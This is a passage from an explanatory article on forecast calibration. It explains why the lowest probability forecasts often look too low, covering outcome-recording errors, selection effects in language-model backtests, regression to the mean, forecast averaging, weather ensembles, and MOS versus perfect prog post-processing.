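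The share of non-events recorded as "yes" is the error rate that matters for low-probability bins. The check found one such error among roughly 70 non-events, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.04% to 7.7%. The rate may also be lower for far-fetched events, since a checker is less likely to believe they happened.

People also make these errors. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket has repeatedly settled markets in mistaken or controversial ways. They also show that errors in the record can give inaccurate forecasts better scores than accurate ones. In their model, the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and a fixed share of outcomes is recorded the wrong way round. If that share is 1%, a forecaster who knows every true probability gets a better logarithmic score by never going below 2% or above 98%. The gain is only about 0.0002 per question because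 few events in the model are rare, and it would be larger in a record made up mostly of rare events.

An analyst who knows both error rates can solve the formula above for p. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) describes Ferro's more general correction for forecast scores. Usually the rates are unknown, and it is easier to check every "yes" in the lowest bins by hand. A record of 1,000 forecasts of 1% would contain about 20 "yes" outcomes. Bosse and colleagues report that checking a question took 13 minutes on average, so checking all 20 would take a little over four hours.

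### Which questions get asked and kept

The way forecasts are selected for the record can also make sound forecasts look too low. For example, a company gives each of its 1,000 suppliers a 2% chance of failing within the year, and 20 fail. The company records forecasts only for suppliers that later miss a delivery, which are 15 of those that fail and 85 of the others. The record then contains 100 forecasts of 2% and 15 failures. The forecasts were right for the suppliers as a whole, but the company chose which ones to record using information that arrived after it made them.

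A new forecast made after the missed delivery would be a fair test because it would meet Dawid's condition that an analyst may select cases only by what was known before the outcome. The correct forecast at that point would be 15%. If the company still said 2%, its forecast would actually be too low.

The most extreme selection is to examine forecasts only after a disaster, which makes the people who always predict calamity look best. Hoga and Lehmann cite work by Lerch and colleagues on this "forecaster's dilemma", which arises because forecasts get far more attention after events such as the 2008 financial crisis. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts* (2022) recommends always pairing checks restricted to extreme outcomes with an ordinary calibration plot, which includes the days when nothing extreme happened.

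Dropping questions that attracted few forecasters can also leave too many "yes" outcomes in the record, because people are more likely to join a question once the event seems to be under way. Counting only the people who had joined by the time of the forecast avoids this bias.

Tests of language models are especially prone to these errors because researchers rarely want to wait for events to happen. They usually backtest, which means asking a model about events that took place after its training data ended but whose outcomes are already known. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one such dataset, and at least 10% in another, had closed ahead of schedule. One of these questions asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, in a set whose questions all closed between June 2023 and January 2024. A model that knows how the set was made can work out that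 the answer is "yes" because the question closed early, but a model that treats the question as open will give a probability well below 100%, which will look too low.

The same flaw may account for part of the gap Nel found for language models on Kalshi. If some of those questions had later deadlines and closed early because the event happened, the low forecasts were better than they look.

Researchers can also write questions from news articles after the fact, but newspapers mostly report things that happened. One question in such a dataset is whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Any sensible forecast would be far below 1%, but the answer is "yes". Paleka and colleagues judge that over 90% of the questions in this set are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance. They trained a small language model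 from 2021 on some of the questions and gave it no news. On questions with four options, it picked the right answer up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so the wording alone reveals many of the answers.

Adding copies of the questions, altered so that the answer is reversed, helps balance such a set, but it doesn't make the questions more like those people ask before an event.

Models may also have seen the outcomes in their training data. This hides miscalibration, because a model that remembers the answer can give a probability near 0% or 100% and be right. But trying to remove the affected questions can create a false gap between forecasts and outcomes if the filter drops confident forecasts only when they were right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested three models on 568 questions and removed the 27.1% on which all three gave a probability below 5% or above 95%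 and were right.

The filter depends on the outcome. If all three models correctly give 100 events a 2% chance, about two of them will happen. The filter keeps those and deletes the rest, so the models look badly wrong about rare events. The study also reports results for the full set of questions, which avoids this error but includes the leaked answers.

Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible outcome could have been confirmed by the time of the test. This removes the early closings, but it leaves few questions for new models, whose training data ends only a few months before the test. The most reliable method is to collect forecasts on questions that are still open and wait for all the deadlines to pass, which can take months or years.

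## Why does random error make the lowest forecasts too low?

Random error alone can make the lowest forecasts too low, even when the record is complete, every outcome is recorded correctly and the forecaster has no tendency to err in one direction. A forecast ends up among the lowest partly because the event is unlikely and partly because error pushed the number down, so events in the lowest bin are, on average, more likely than forecast.

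Suppose a forecaster rates 2,000 events, half with a true chance of 2% and half with a true chance of 20%. The forecaster mistakes 10% of the events in each group for the other kind.

| | Events with a true chance of 2% | Events with a true chance of 20% | Number that happen | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 2% | 900 | 100 | 18 + 20 = 38 | 3.8% |
| Forecast 20% | 100 | 900 | 2 + 180 = 182 | 18.2% |

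Events forecast at 2% happen nearly twice as often as stated. The 100 misjudged events make up a tenth of that bin but more than half of the events in it that happen. The 100 events misplaced in the other direction change the 20% bin much less in relative terms. Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean. Over the whole set, the forecasts add up to 220 and 220 events happen, so the forecaster has no overall bias towards "yes" or "no".

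### The size of the effect

Real errors vary in size, and log-odds make them easier to handle. Suppose the true log-odds of the events follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance T. Each forecast's log-odds equal the true log-odds plus a normal error with mean 0 and variance S, independent of the true value. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) uses a model of this kind with m = 0, which corresponds to a probability of 50%.

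For normally distributed quantities, the expected value of one, given the other, moves in proportion to their covariance divided by the variance of the known one. Here the covariance of the true and forecast log-odds is T, because the error is unrelated to the truth, and the variance of the forecasts is T + S. This gives

expected true log-odds = m + r × (forecast log-odds − m), where r = T/(T + S)

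The ratio r is the share of the variation among forecasts that comes from real differences between events. If a forecast lies far from m, on average only a share r of that distance is real, and the rest is error.

For example, let m be the log-odds of 10%, which is −2.20, and let T = 2.25 and S = 1. About two-thirds of the events then have a true chance between 2.4% and 33%. A typical error turns a true 10% into a forecast of about 4% or 23%. For an event forecast at 1%:

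1. r = 2.25/3.25 = 0.692.
2. The log-odds of 1% are −4.60, which is 2.40 below m.
3. The expected true log-odds are −2.20 − 0.692 × 2.40 = −3.86.
4. Converted back to a probability, this is 2.1%.

The 2.1% is the median true chance of the events forecast at 1%. The average is higher, at 2.8%. True log-odds in this group still vary around −3.86, with a variance of T × (1 − r) = 0.69 and a standard deviation of 0.83. One standard deviation below the median is a true chance of 0.9%, and one above is 4.6%. Near zero, a step up in log-odds changes the probability more than an equal step down, so the events above the median raise the average more than those below reduce it. A calibration plot shows the average, because it plots the share of events that happen.

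| Forecast | Median true chance | Average true chance (the height on the plot) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 10% | 12% |
| 50% | 34% | 36% |
| 90% | 70% | 68% |

The curve crosses the diagonal at about 18%. Forecasts below that are too low and forecasts above it are too high, although the errors in log-odds average zero.

Written as the calibration line used earlier, the formula for the median has slope b = r and intercept a = (1 − r) × m. An unbiased forecaster with some random error should therefore have a slope below 1.

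The effect also depends on how much the events' true chances differ. With no error, S = 0 and r = 1, and forecasts are right at every level. If every event has the same true chance, T = 0 and r = 0, so forecasts differ only because of error and every bin has the same observed frequency. The same forecaster, with S still at 1, looks much worse calibrated when the events are similar. If T is 0.25 instead of 2.25, r falls to 0.2, and the median true chance of events forecast at 1% rises from 2.1% to 6.4%. S also includes error from unreliable inputs to the forecast.

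### Too extreme and too moderate at once

An analyst who knew the true chances could group the 2,000 events by those instead. The 1,000 events with a true chance of 2% received an average forecast of 3.8%, because 900 were forecast at 2% and 100 at 20%. The events with a true chance of 20% received an average forecast of 18.2%. This grouping makes the forecasts look too moderate, with the small chances too high, whereas grouping by forecast makes them look too extreme.

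Psychological studies of how people revise their opinions compared average judgements with known probabilities and generally found the judgements too moderate. Calibration studies compared the frequency of correct answers with the probabilities people stated and generally found the judgements too extreme. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) reanalysed three studies and got both results from the same data, depending on the method of analysis. They then reproduced both results with a model in which random error disturbs accurate judgements.

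The same reversal may explain the common belief that people overestimate small risks and underestimate large ones. The belief rests partly on a classic study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein. Gigerenzer (2015), in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, reports a reanalysis that attributed most of the pattern to regression to the mean. Even where the pattern holds, it is consistent with a low-probability bin above the diagonal, because the pattern concerns risks that really are small, while the bin contains risks that someone has judged to be small.

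Gigerenzer goes further and calls miscalibration an artefact produced by researchers who mistake people's unsystematic errors for systematic ones. Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996) disagree in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, pointing out that the oldest measure of overconfidence, average confidence minus the share of correct answers, is the same however the data are grouped. In the example of the 2,000 events, random error leaves this measure at zero. The average confidence that an event will not happen is 89%, and 89% of the events do not happen.

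In their own experiment, they gave 39 students personality profiles of other students and asked them to predict how those students had answered 78 questions about habits and preferred jobs. Average confidence was 72.1%, but only 59.6% of the predictions were right.

Budescu, Wallsten and Au (1997), two of whom had proposed the error explanation, then tested it. They devised a method to estimate how much overconfidence random error alone would produce, applied it to new data, and found clear overconfidence beyond that level. Using the same data, Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000) report in *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges* that the vast majority of respondents showed this excess overconfidence.

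In reply, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) argue in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* that random error does not always cancel out in these tests, because the confidence scale starts at 50%. People who are purely guessing should say 50%, and any error can only raise that number. Error alone therefore pushes average confidence above accuracy on hard questions and below it on very easy ones. Their review of studies with two-choice general knowledge questions found "very little support" for a bias in how people think. Once they allowed for the ends of the scale and another statistical artefact, the tendency to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones almost vanished.

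That argument weakens the evidence from Brenner and colleagues but probably does not remove it. Accuracy in their experiment was close to the 50% floor, so random error could have raised average confidence somewhat. But typical errors would have to be well over 25 percentage points to produce the whole 12.5-point gap. The debate continued for years. *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* criticized Erev and colleagues in 2000, and Olsson, Juslin and Winman answered another set of critics in *The role of random error in confidence judgment* (2008). Random error most likely explains part of the pattern in most studies and all of it in some.

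This dispute matters less to people who rely on the forecasts. Calling the gap an artefact makes sense if the question is whether people's thinking is biased, but an insurer still faces events that are forecast at 2% and happen 3.8% of the time. The cause does matter when choosing a remedy, because averaging several judgements reduces random error but not a bias that all the judges share.

### Ignorance is not the problem

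The forecaster who mixes up 10% of the events can still be calibrated. If they know how often the mix-ups occur, they could say 3.8% instead of 2% and 18.2% instead of 20%. Both forecasts would then be calibrated, although the forecaster would know no more about any event than before. Someone who cannot tell the two kinds of event apart at all can also be calibrated by saying 11% every time.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibrated | Brier score |
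|---|---|---|---|
| Knows every true chance | 2% and 20% | Yes | 0.0898 |
| Mixes up 10%, allows for it | 3.8% and 18.2% | Yes | 0.0927 |
| Mixes up 10%, does not allow for it | 2% and 20% | No | 0.0930 |
| Cannot tell them apart | 11% | Yes | 0.0979 |

Ignorance reduces discrimination, but it causes miscalibration only if the forecaster doesn't move far enough towards the base rate to compensate. In the log-odds example, a forecaster whose evidence points to 1% should forecast 2.8%.

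Baron and colleagues think many people make some such allowance without being told to. A person who has seen only one or two pieces of evidence, all pointing the same way, may realize that the rest could point the other way and state a less extreme probability. Their model represents this by multiplying the forecaster's log-odds by a number c below 1. They note that this adjustment may improve the person's calibration.

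Multiplying log-odds by c moves a forecast towards 50%, which is the right direction only if the event is about as likely as not before any evidence comes in. For rare events it overcorrects. Suppose the typical event has a chance of 0.1%, T and S are as before, and the evidence on one event also points to 0.1%. The correct forecast is 0.14%, which is close to 0.1% because the evidence agrees with the typical chance. Multiplying the log-odds by 0.692 gives 0.8%, nearly six times the correct forecast.

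So a forecaster needs to know how often similar events happen, and must choose sensibly which events count as similar. Suppose a safety engineer estimates from the evidence on a valve that it has a 0.01% chance of failing this year. If 1% of similar valves fail each year and such estimates are often wrong, the engineer should give a forecast well above 0.01%. If such estimates have proved very accurate, 0.01% needs little change.

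### Zero events in fifty runs

Weather services often run a simulation many times with slightly different starting conditions and use the share of runs that produce an event as its probability. Even if the model is perfect, this share contains random error because the number of runs is limited. With 50 runs, an event with a true chance of 2% will appear in no runs 36% of the time (0.98^50), giving a forecast of 0%. It will appear in exactly one run 37% of the time, giving a forecast of 2%, and in two or more runs 26% of the time, giving a forecast of 4% or higher.

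A forecast of 0% made this way is bound to be too low, since some of the events that appear in no run will happen. In *Constructing Probability Forecasts*, a set of lectures on seasonal climate forecasting, Tippett (2010) warns that a count of zero may mean only that the event is rare compared with the number of runs. In one example, the simulations gave a 0% chance that the summer temperature in 1972 would be in the top 15% of the range, but it was.

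The usual remedy is to combine the count with an assumption about how likely the event was beforehand. If every probability from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely before the runs, the average after seeing k events in n runs is

(k + 1)/(n + 2)

With no events in 50 runs, the formula gives 1/52, or 1.9%. It moves the estimate towards an assumed base rate of 50%, which counts as much as two extra runs.

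An assumed base rate of 50% is too high for most events that fail to appear in 50 runs. A more general formula replaces it with the actual base rate, R, and gives it the weight of w extra runs:

(k + w × R)/(n + w)

If events of this kind happen 1% of the time and the base rate counts as much as 100 runs, then no events in 50 runs gives an estimate of 1/150, or 0.7%. One event in 50 runs gives 2/150, or 1.3%, instead of the raw 2%. The weight w should be large if the events all have similar chances and small if their chances differ a lot, just as r is small when T is small.

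Another way to avoid zeros is to fit a smooth distribution to the runs and read the probability from it. In Tippett's example, a bell curve with the same average and spread as the runs gave the 1972 event a small probability instead of zero. The Brier skill score, which measures improvement in the Brier score over always forecasting the base rate, rose from 0.46 to 0.52. But the probability then depends on the curve's shape far from the runs, where there is nothing to check it against. The heavy-rain forecasts that Allen and colleagues tested were badly wrong there when the fitted distribution's tail was too thin.

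The same problem arises with historical counts. A factory with a 2% chance of fire each year has the same 36% chance of going 50 years without one, so neither the record nor the simulation justifies a forecast of zero.

### The lowest of many estimates

Choosing the lowest of several estimates makes the error larger, because the choice favours estimates that are too low. Suppose a company compares 20 sites for a warehouse and picks the one with the lowest estimated chance of flooding. If the true chance is 2% at every site, the estimates differ only because of error. With an error variance of 1 in log-odds, the lowest of 20 errors is on average 1.87 below zero, so the chosen site would typically have an estimate of about 0.3%.

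| Estimates compared | Typical lowest estimate | True chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 2% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 2% |

The same figures apply when a manager asks several consultants about one risk and passes on the lowest estimate. With 100 estimates, the one passed on is typically too low by a factor of about 12, even if nobody involved is biased.

When the sites really do differ, the site with the lowest estimate is still the best choice, but its estimate is too low. With the values used earlier (a median of 10%, T = 2.25 and S = 1), the lowest of 20 estimates is typically about 0.4%, but events with that forecast happen about 1.5% of the time.

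If the errors are independent and the base rate and variances are right, the company can solve the problem by moving every estimate towards the base rate before choosing a site. The formula gives the expected true value for an estimate of a given size, and learning that the 19 other estimates were higher doesn't change that value. The company would then enter 1.5% for its chosen site instead of 0.4%. It cannot make this correction well if it has only the lowest estimate and doesn't know how many others there were or how much they varied.

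### Averaging several forecasters

Averaging is the simplest way to reduce random error. If four forecasters judge the same events and their errors are independent, the average of their log-odds has an error variance of S/4. In the running example, this raises r from 0.69 to 0.9, and events with a forecast of 1% happen 1.4% of the time instead of 2.8%.

The result depends on whether we average the forecasters' probabilities or their log-odds, because near 0% or 100% a probability has more room for error on one side than the other. Suppose an event has a true chance of 1%, and three forecasters have log-odds that are too low by 2.31, exactly right and too high by 2.31. Their probabilities are 0.1%, 1% and 9.2%. The average of the log-odds corresponds to 1%, and the median is also 1%, but the average probability is 3.4%. Adding more forecasters doesn't remove this bias. If their errors in log-odds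 average zero and have a variance of 1, the average probability for a 1% event approaches about 1.6% as the number of forecasters grows.

Baron and colleagues noticed that this could not be the whole explanation, because medians were also too moderate. Their explanation is that each forecaster sensibly gives a less extreme probability to allow for what they don't know, although the group as a whole knows more than any member.

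Suppose an event has a base rate of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and three forecasters each know a different fact that divides the odds by three. Each forecasts 3.6% (odds of 1 to 27), which is correct given what they know. Someone who knew all three facts, and knew that they were independent evidence, would forecast 0.4% (odds of 1 to 243). The three forecasts are calibrated, but their average is still 3.6%, about nine times too high. If all three forecasters had known the same fact, 3.6% would have been right.

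Ariely and colleagues tested both situations. For separate knowledge, they used the answers of 60 Swedish students to 120 questions, such as which of two countries has more people. They turned each answer into a probability that a statement was true, and averaged the probabilities across groups of various sizes.

| Students averaged | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Statements on the correct side of 50% |
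|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.174 | 0.009 | 0.085 | 82% |
| 6 | 0.148 | 0.034 | 0.136 | 90% |
| 60 | 0.142 | 0.056 | 0.164 | 95% |

Individual students were fairly well calibrated. As the groups grew, the averages became too moderate and their miscalibration increased sixfold, but the averages separated true statements from false ones so much better that the Brier score still improved. Most of the improvement came with the first six students.

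To study shared knowledge, the researchers used an experiment in which every respondent estimated the chance that a skeleton was a man's from the same single measure of bone density. They chose the numbers so that they could calculate the true probability. Individual estimates varied widely around it, but the average of 20 people's estimates was close to it over the whole range. Averaging therefore removed the error here without making the forecasts too moderate.

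Averaging can also improve calibration when the individual forecasts are too extreme. In a new experiment by Ariely and colleagues, single respondents were clearly too extreme, but averages over 32 or more of them were almost perfectly calibrated. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes this improvement and also notes that an average of well-calibrated forecasts may be poorly calibrated. Both effects fit the results from the forecasting websites described earlier, where individuals' forecasts were too extreme and the community's were too close to 50%.

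Ariely and colleagues found that averaging two respondents' answers to the same question gave a small but consistent benefit, whereas averaging two answers that one respondent gave at different times gave none. Averaging two people can help more because they may know different things, while one person's two answers differ only by that person's random error.

An average that is too moderate can be pushed back out. Baron and colleagues replace the average probability p with

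p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

which multiplies its log-odds by a. A value of a above 1 makes the forecast more extreme. They found that this improved Brier scores for forecasts of international events, but in later work they met cases where the best value was below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were far too extreme. The best value depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, which nobody usually knows. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a post on an online forum, objects that the method gives the analyst one more number to choose.

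For rare events, it also matters which point the forecast moves away from. Multiplying the log-odds moves a forecast away from 50%, but Satopää and Ungar (2015) argue that averages should move away from the overall mean of the quantity, which for yes-or-no events is the base rate. The two rules can move a forecast in opposite directions. Suppose the base rate is 1% and three forecasters with separate information all say 2%. Each has found a reason to think the event is about twice as likely as usual, so together they have grounds for a forecast of nearly 8%, which is the result of tripling the distance from the base rate in log-odds. The 2% average is therefore already too low, and tripling the log-odds themselves lowers it to about 1 in 118,000, roughly 9,000 times below the right forecast.

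## What happens when a forecast rests on another forecast that is unreliable?

Many forecasts use another forecast as an input. A fruit grower estimating the chance of frost starts from the regional temperature forecast, and a bank estimating defaults may start from an unemployment forecast. If forecasters treat the upstream forecast as exact, their low probabilities will be too low. This is the regression effect from the last section, but here the forecaster can often measure the upstream forecast's error and allow for it.

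Suppose tonight's regional forecast is 5°C. The grower knows from past readings that the difference between the orchard's temperature and the regional temperature is normally distributed, with a mean of 0°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. The freezing point is 2.5 standard deviations below 5°C, so the chance of frost seems to be 0.6%.

But the 2°C spread applies to nights when the regional temperature was 5°C, not nights when the forecast was 5°C. If the regional temperature typically differs from the forecast by 3°C, the grower faces both errors. The variances of independent errors add, so the total spread is √(2² + 3²) = 3.6°C. Freezing is then 1.39 standard deviations below 5°C, and the chance of frost is 8.3%. A grower who ignored the forecast error would expect about 6 frosts in 1,000 such nights, when the average would be about 83.

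Most of these frosts happen because the regional forecast was badly wrong. When frost follows a forecast of 5°C, the region is on average 4.6°C colder than forecast, and the orchard is another 2°C colder than the region.

| Regional forecast | Chance of frost if the forecast is exact | Chance of frost with a 3°C forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| 8°C | 0.003% | 1.3% |
| 5°C | 0.6% | 8.3% |
| 2°C | 16% | 29% |
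| 0°C | 50% | 50% |
| −2°C | 84% | 71% |
| −5°C | 99.4% | 92% |

The extra error widens the range of possible temperatures, so more of them fall on the other side of 0°C from the forecast. This makes frost more likely after a forecast above freezing and less likely after one below freezing. A grower who ignores this error therefore gives probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1, and the relative error is largest for the rarest events. When the forecast is 2°C, the chance of frost is nearly twice the grower's figure, and at 8°C it is about 400 times as high.

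These figures apply when the regional forecast is right on average. If the region is typically 1°C colder than forecast, the chance of frost after a forecast of 5°C rises to 13%.

### Perfect prog and model output statistics

Weather services faced this problem early because the first computer simulations predicted little more than pressure and wind high above the ground. Forecasters needed statistics to turn these into a temperature or a chance of rain in a particular town. Glahn, a meteorologist who joined the US Weather Bureau in 1958, describes an early attempt in the history *Operational NWP Postprocessing*. In 1948, William Klein related five-day winter rainfall in the Tennessee Valley to maps of the air flow about 3 km up.

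On new data, Klein's method beat the official forecaster when it used observed maps, picking the right rainfall class about two-thirds of the time. With maps that forecasters had drawn in advance, it was right only about a quarter of the time and did worse than the official forecaster. Both tests used the same link between air flow and rain, so the drop in accuracy came from the maps.

Klein's approach became known as perfect prog, short for "perfect prognosis", because it treats the upstream forecast as if it were perfect. The alternative is model output statistics, or MOS. *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* (2020) traces the two methods to papers by Klein and colleagues in 1959 and by Glahn and Lowry in 1972. Marzban, Kalnay and Sandgathe, in *More on MOS, Perfect Prog, and More*, give the equations, which in simplified notation are:

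- Perfect prog: fit y = f(x observed) + error, then forecast f(x simulated)
- MOS: fit y = f(x simulated) + error, then forecast f(x simulated)

Here y is the local outcome, such as the orchard's temperature, and x is the large-scale condition, such as the regional temperature. Both methods put the simulated value into f when they make a forecast, but they differ in the data they use to find f and the size of the error. Perfect prog would give the grower the 2°C spread between region and orchard. MOS compares the orchard's temperature with past regional forecasts, so its 3.6°C spread includes the upstream error without a separate measurement.

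The upstream forecast's error usually grows with lead time, and perfect prog does not account for this. In an example from CAWCR's *Common Verification Methods*, perfect prog forecasts of wind at sea had a correlation of 0.789 with the observed wind when they used conditions simulated for the current hour, and 0.595 when they used conditions simulated for 36 hours ahead.

Marzban, Sandgathe and Kalnay (2006), in *Utilizing Reanalysis Data in MOS or Perfect Prog*, compared the two methods mathematically, without using weather data. They expected MOS to have the smaller mean squared error, bias and error variance. MOS should have the smaller mean squared error because regression finds the rule with the smallest average squared error for the inputs it is given, and MOS is fitted to the same kind of input that it will later use. Perfect prog finds the best rule for observed conditions, which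 are not available when the forecast is made.

They also examined a third method, RAN, which uses a reanalysis (a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a simulation). RAN predicts the reanalysis value from the simulated value, then predicts the local outcome from the reanalysis value. They expected RAN to give more certain forecasts than the other two methods, but with a larger mean squared error than MOS.

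MOS does not always give the more moderate probability. *A Case Study of Perfect Prog vs MOS POP Forecasts* (1989) describes a day when the two methods used different simulations, both accurate and with nearly identical humidity and rainfall. Perfect prog gave Albany, New York, a 30% chance of rain and MOS gave it 70%. The choice of method can therefore matter more than the choice of simulation, though one day is not enough to tell which method is better calibrated.

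### What MOS costs

As the upstream forecast gets worse, MOS probabilities move towards the base rate. Suppose the regional temperature averages 8°C with a standard deviation of 6°C, and the simulated temperature has the same average and spread. Let c be the correlation between the simulated and the actual temperature, which falls as the forecast reaches further ahead. With a long archive, MOS would then predict an orchard temperature of

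8 + c × (simulated temperature − 8)

with a spread of √(36 × (1 − c²) + 4). The table shows the resulting chances of frost. Perfect prog gives the same probability at every range.

| | Perfect prog, any range | MOS, c = 0.9 | MOS, c = 0.7 | MOS, c = 0.4 | MOS, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated −5°C | 99.4% | 87% | 59% | 32% | 10% |
| Simulated 5°C | 0.6% | 5.4% | 11% | 12% | 10% |
| Simulated 10°C | Below 0.0001% | 0.15% | 2.3% | 6.6% | 10% |
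| Nights per 1,000 with a forecast of 50% or more | 91 | 69 | 28 | 0.4 | 0 |

Frost occurs on about 103 nights in 1,000. The MOS probabilities are calibrated in every column, but at a correlation of 0.4 they reach 50% on fewer than one night in 2,000. A grower who lights heaters only when frost is more likely than not would almost never light them. The problem is the simulation, which no longer distinguishes cold nights from mild ones reliably. The grower should act at a lower probability that reflects the cost of heating and the value of the crop.

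MOS also needs a long archive of forecasts from a simulation that has not changed, because each upgrade changes the errors it was fitted to correct. Perfect prog needs only observations and works with any simulation. Glahn saw in the 1960s that the statistics should relate local weather to actual forecasts, but the simulations were changing too fast for anyone to build an archive, and managers had no interest in collecting one.

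Weather centres now get around this by running the current version of a simulation on past dates. *Ensemble Reliability and the Signal-to-Noise Paradox in ECMWF Subseasonal Forecasts* (Roberts and Vitart, 2025) uses a set of such runs from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with 3,120 start dates between 1959 and 2023.

Even a long archive contains few examples of rare events, so forecasting services often pool data from many stations to fit one equation. This can make low probabilities too high at some stations. Goff (2004), in *Reliability Trends of the Global Forecast System Model Output Statistical Guidance*, checked two years of MOS rain forecasts for 20 sites in the northeastern United States. Probabilities of up to 40% were about 5 percentage points too high on average, and about 12 points too high at six New England sites in the colder half of the year. Probabilities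 of 60% or more were about 5 points too low, so forecasts at both ends of the range were too close to the middle.

Goff suspects that sharing equations across large regions is part of the cause. For the colder months, northern Vermont shared its equations with stations around the Great Lakes, which get more moisture from the lakes. The simulation also produced too much light rain and snow over valleys, where most of the stations are. Automatic gauges that miss light snow may have added to the gap, but they cannot explain all of it. At Albany, MOS gave a 30% chance of rain for the next 12 hours on 113 occasions, and measurable rain or snow fell on only 11 of them. If 30% was right, the gauge would have had to miss about two-thirds of the wet periods.

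The method still helps with the newest simulations. *Statistical post-processing yields accurate probabilistic forecasts from Artificial Intelligence weather models* (2025) applies this kind of correction to AIFS, the European Centre's AI weather model, and to two conventional forecasts. A blend of all three corrected forecasts was significantly better than a blend of the two conventional ones.

### Passing the uncertainty on

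A weather service can pass on a range of possible inputs as an ensemble, the set of simulation runs described earlier, instead of measuring the upstream error afterwards. The downstream forecaster calculates a probability for each run, or member, and averages the probabilities.

Suppose five ensemble members give regional temperatures of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9°C. With the 2°C spread between region and orchard, the chances of frost are 31%, 6.7%, 0.6%, 0.02% and almost zero, which average 7.6%. A grower who averaged the temperatures first would get 5°C and a 0.6% chance of frost, because that ignores the differences among the members.

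The calculation is reliable only if the ensemble's spread matches the real uncertainty. If the members were 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6°C, the calculation would give an average chance of frost of 0.9%, even if the real uncertainty was as large as before. Roberts and Vitart explain the usual rule that, over many forecasts, the standard deviation of the members should equal the typical error of the ensemble's average, apart from a small correction for the number of members.

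Some ensembles have far too little spread for the size of their errors. *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026) presents a 16-member system that forecasts storms from radar images. Its spread was only about 0.43 times its error at every lead time, and the paper describes too little spread as the common situation for radar ensembles. If the grower's regional ensemble had the same ratio, its spread would be 1.3°C when its error was 3°C, and the chance of frost after a forecast of 5°C would be calculated as 1.8% instead of 8.3%.

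A rank histogram shows the problem without using probabilities. *Xaurora* (2026), a paper on an AI weather model, describes sorting the ensemble members from lowest to highest and counting how often the actual value lands in each gap between them or beyond either end. The histogram is flat if the ensemble is calibrated and U-shaped if the spread is too small, because the actual value then falls outside the ensemble too often. With 16 members, it should fall outside in 2 of 17 cases, or 12%. If the spread were only 0.43 times the error, it would fall outside in nearly half.

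Ensembles can also spread too widely, which makes low probabilities too high. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) found too little spread in a group of AI climate models and too much in an ensemble from a conventional climate model. The AI models' shortfall was clearest in yearly averages. It was weaker in monthly averages, and it was not statistically significant over the period outside their training data. Other ensembles have about the right spread. Roberts and Vitart found that, in the set with 3,120 start dates, the European Centre's forecasts of daily pressure patterns over the North Atlantic were well calibrated at all ranges up to 46 days.

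A matching spread and error do not prove that the probabilities are right. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, show that, for large samples and apart from random variation,

spread² − error² = −(bias)² + V − 2C

The bias is the average difference between the simulated and actual values. V is the variance of the simulated weather over the whole record minus the variance of the real weather. C is the covariance between ensemble members minus their covariance with the truth. The three terms can cancel, so a faulty ensemble can pass the test.

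In one of their simulated cases, the bias was 0, the simulated weather had a variance of 0.6 instead of 1, and C was −0.2, so the right-hand side is −0.4 + 0.4 = 0. The ensemble's spread matched its error and the rank histogram was flat, but the ensemble greatly underestimated the chance of extreme events because its weather varied too little. With these numbers, when the ensemble's average is 1.1 standard deviations above normal, it gives about a 4.5% chance of a value in the top 5%, while the real chance is about 25%.

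For the same reason, widening the ensemble is not always the right fix when its spread is smaller than the error. If the simulated weather varies too much or is biased, a wider ensemble can make the spread match the error while making the forecasts worse. Dirkson and Buehner therefore recommend checking the bias, the variance and the correlations separately.

An ensemble cannot represent an error that all its members share. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) includes a weather forecast in which every member missed what happened six to seven and a half days ahead. The paper suggests offering betting odds whose implied probabilities add up to more than 100%, with the excess showing how uncertain the forecaster is about the model.

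### When the source is a calculation

Calculations and scientific arguments are upstream sources too. An engineer's report may put the chance of a pump failure at one in a million, but that number holds only if the report contains no serious mistake. Let p be the probability given by the source, r the chance that the source is sound, and q the probability of the event if it is not. Then

P = r × p + (1 − r) × q

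Subtracting p from both sides gives P − p = (1 − r) × (q − p). Doubt about the source therefore raises the probability if q is greater than p and lowers it if q is less than p. When p is tiny, almost any q is greater than p. The table uses r = 99% and q = 5%.

| Probability from the source (p) | Probability allowing for error (P) |
|---|---|
| 20% | 19.9% |
| 1% | 1.04% |
| 0.1% | 0.15% |
| 0.001% | 0.051% |
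| 0 | 0.05% |

Suppose an engineer's calculations are wrong 1% of the time, and the event being forecast happens in 5% of those cases. The probability of the event is then at least 1% × 5% = 0.05%, however low the engineer's forecast is. This barely matters for a forecast of 1%, but a forecast of 0.001% is too low by a factor of about 50.

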